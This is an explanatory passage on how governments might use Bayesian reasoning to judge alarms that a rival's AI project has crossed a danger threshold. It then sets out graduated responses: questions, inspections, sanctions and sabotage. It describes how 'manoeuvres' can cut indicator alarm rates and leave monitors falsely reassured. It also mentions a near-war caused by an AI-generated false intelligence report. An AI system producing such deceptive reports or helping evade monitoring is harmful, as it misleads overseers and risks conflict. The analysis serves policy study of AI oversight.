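Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival has crossed the threshold. It has an indicator, such as an estimate of agent compute, that raises an alarm in 80% of cases where the rival has crossed and 10% of cases where it hasn't. In 1,000 such situations, the rival would have crossed in 50, and the indicator would raise an alarm in 40 of them. It would also raise an alarm in 95 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 135 alarms would be correct, so one alarm raises the probability to about 30%.

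The general rule is:

**new odds = old odds × (alarm rate in real cases ÷ alarm rate in other cases)**

Multiplying the old odds of 5 to 95 by the ratio of 8 gives new odds of about 0.42, or a probability of 30%. If a second, independent indicator with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the odds are multiplied by 8 again, to about 3.4, or 77%. The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. After both alarms, an official who started at 1% would reach only 39%, and one who started at 20% would reach 94%.

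Indicators are often not independent. If a company wins a large new customer, it will buy more chips and use more electricity, so both indicators will fire for the same innocent reason. Two intelligence reports may come from one informant, and a rival's disinformation may reach several agencies at once. If the second alarm always follows the first, it adds no evidence and the probability stays at 30%. If the indicators are only partly dependent, and the second fires 90% of the time after a real alarm and 50% of the time after a false one, two alarms would give about 43%.

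Gaming also weakens the evidence. If the four manoeuvres cut the alarm rate in real cases from 80% to 20%, one alarm raises the probability from 5% to only about 10%. The absence of an alarm lowers it only to 4.5%, compared with about 1% without the manoeuvres. A government that does not know about the manoeuvres will be much too reassured when there is no alarm.

### Responding in steps

How sure a government needs to be depends on what it plans to do. If a wrongful attack would be as bad as ignoring a real crossing, it should attack only if it is more than 50% sure. If ignoring the crossing would be four times as bad, that figure falls to 20%, and a single alarm that left the government 30% sure would be enough. People who believe the strategists' account of the stakes could therefore talk themselves into sabotage on weak evidence. The calculation changes if a less drastic step can first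 show whether the alarm is real, or if sabotage achieves little. MIRI's analysis reports that in two tabletop exercises on AI conflict, sabotage slowed AI development but did not stop it.

Asking questions has almost no downside, so one alarm is enough to justify it. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, which could carry such questions. War on the Rocks (2026), an outlet on military affairs, notes that the arrangement has no means of enforcement or verification, but that when rivals share expectations about behaviour, a departure from them can serve as an early warning. An unexplained refusal to answer would be such a departure.

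Two alarms with separate causes would justify demanding an inspection or a comprehension audit. If the state refuses or the project fails the audit, sanctions and limits on chip sales come next, because a government can lift them if it turns out to be wrong. Sabotage should wait until a project has failed the audit and kept expanding, though a deterrer who believes a recursion takes only weeks will not want to wait that long. Hendrycks and Khoja expect gradually escalating responses to show a rival that the threat is serious while giving the rival time to back down.

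Acting on a false alarm would be dangerous. According to War on the Rocks, the United States and China came close to war in spring 2026 because of a false, AI-generated intelligence report. A state sabotaged while complying would also learn that compliance does not protect it, and would have a strong reason to hide its next project.

Waiting for certainty is also risky, because a state can cross the line gradually. If the state's rival overlooks any increase of up to 10% on the previous reading, a project can grow from 10,000 agents to more than 30,000 in a year of monthly increases. The rival should therefore compare each reading with the published limit and respond mildly, with a question, the first time the project exceeds it, even by 500 accelerators. Asking a question commits nobody to an attack, and it prevents the state from later claiming that its rival had accepted the higher number.
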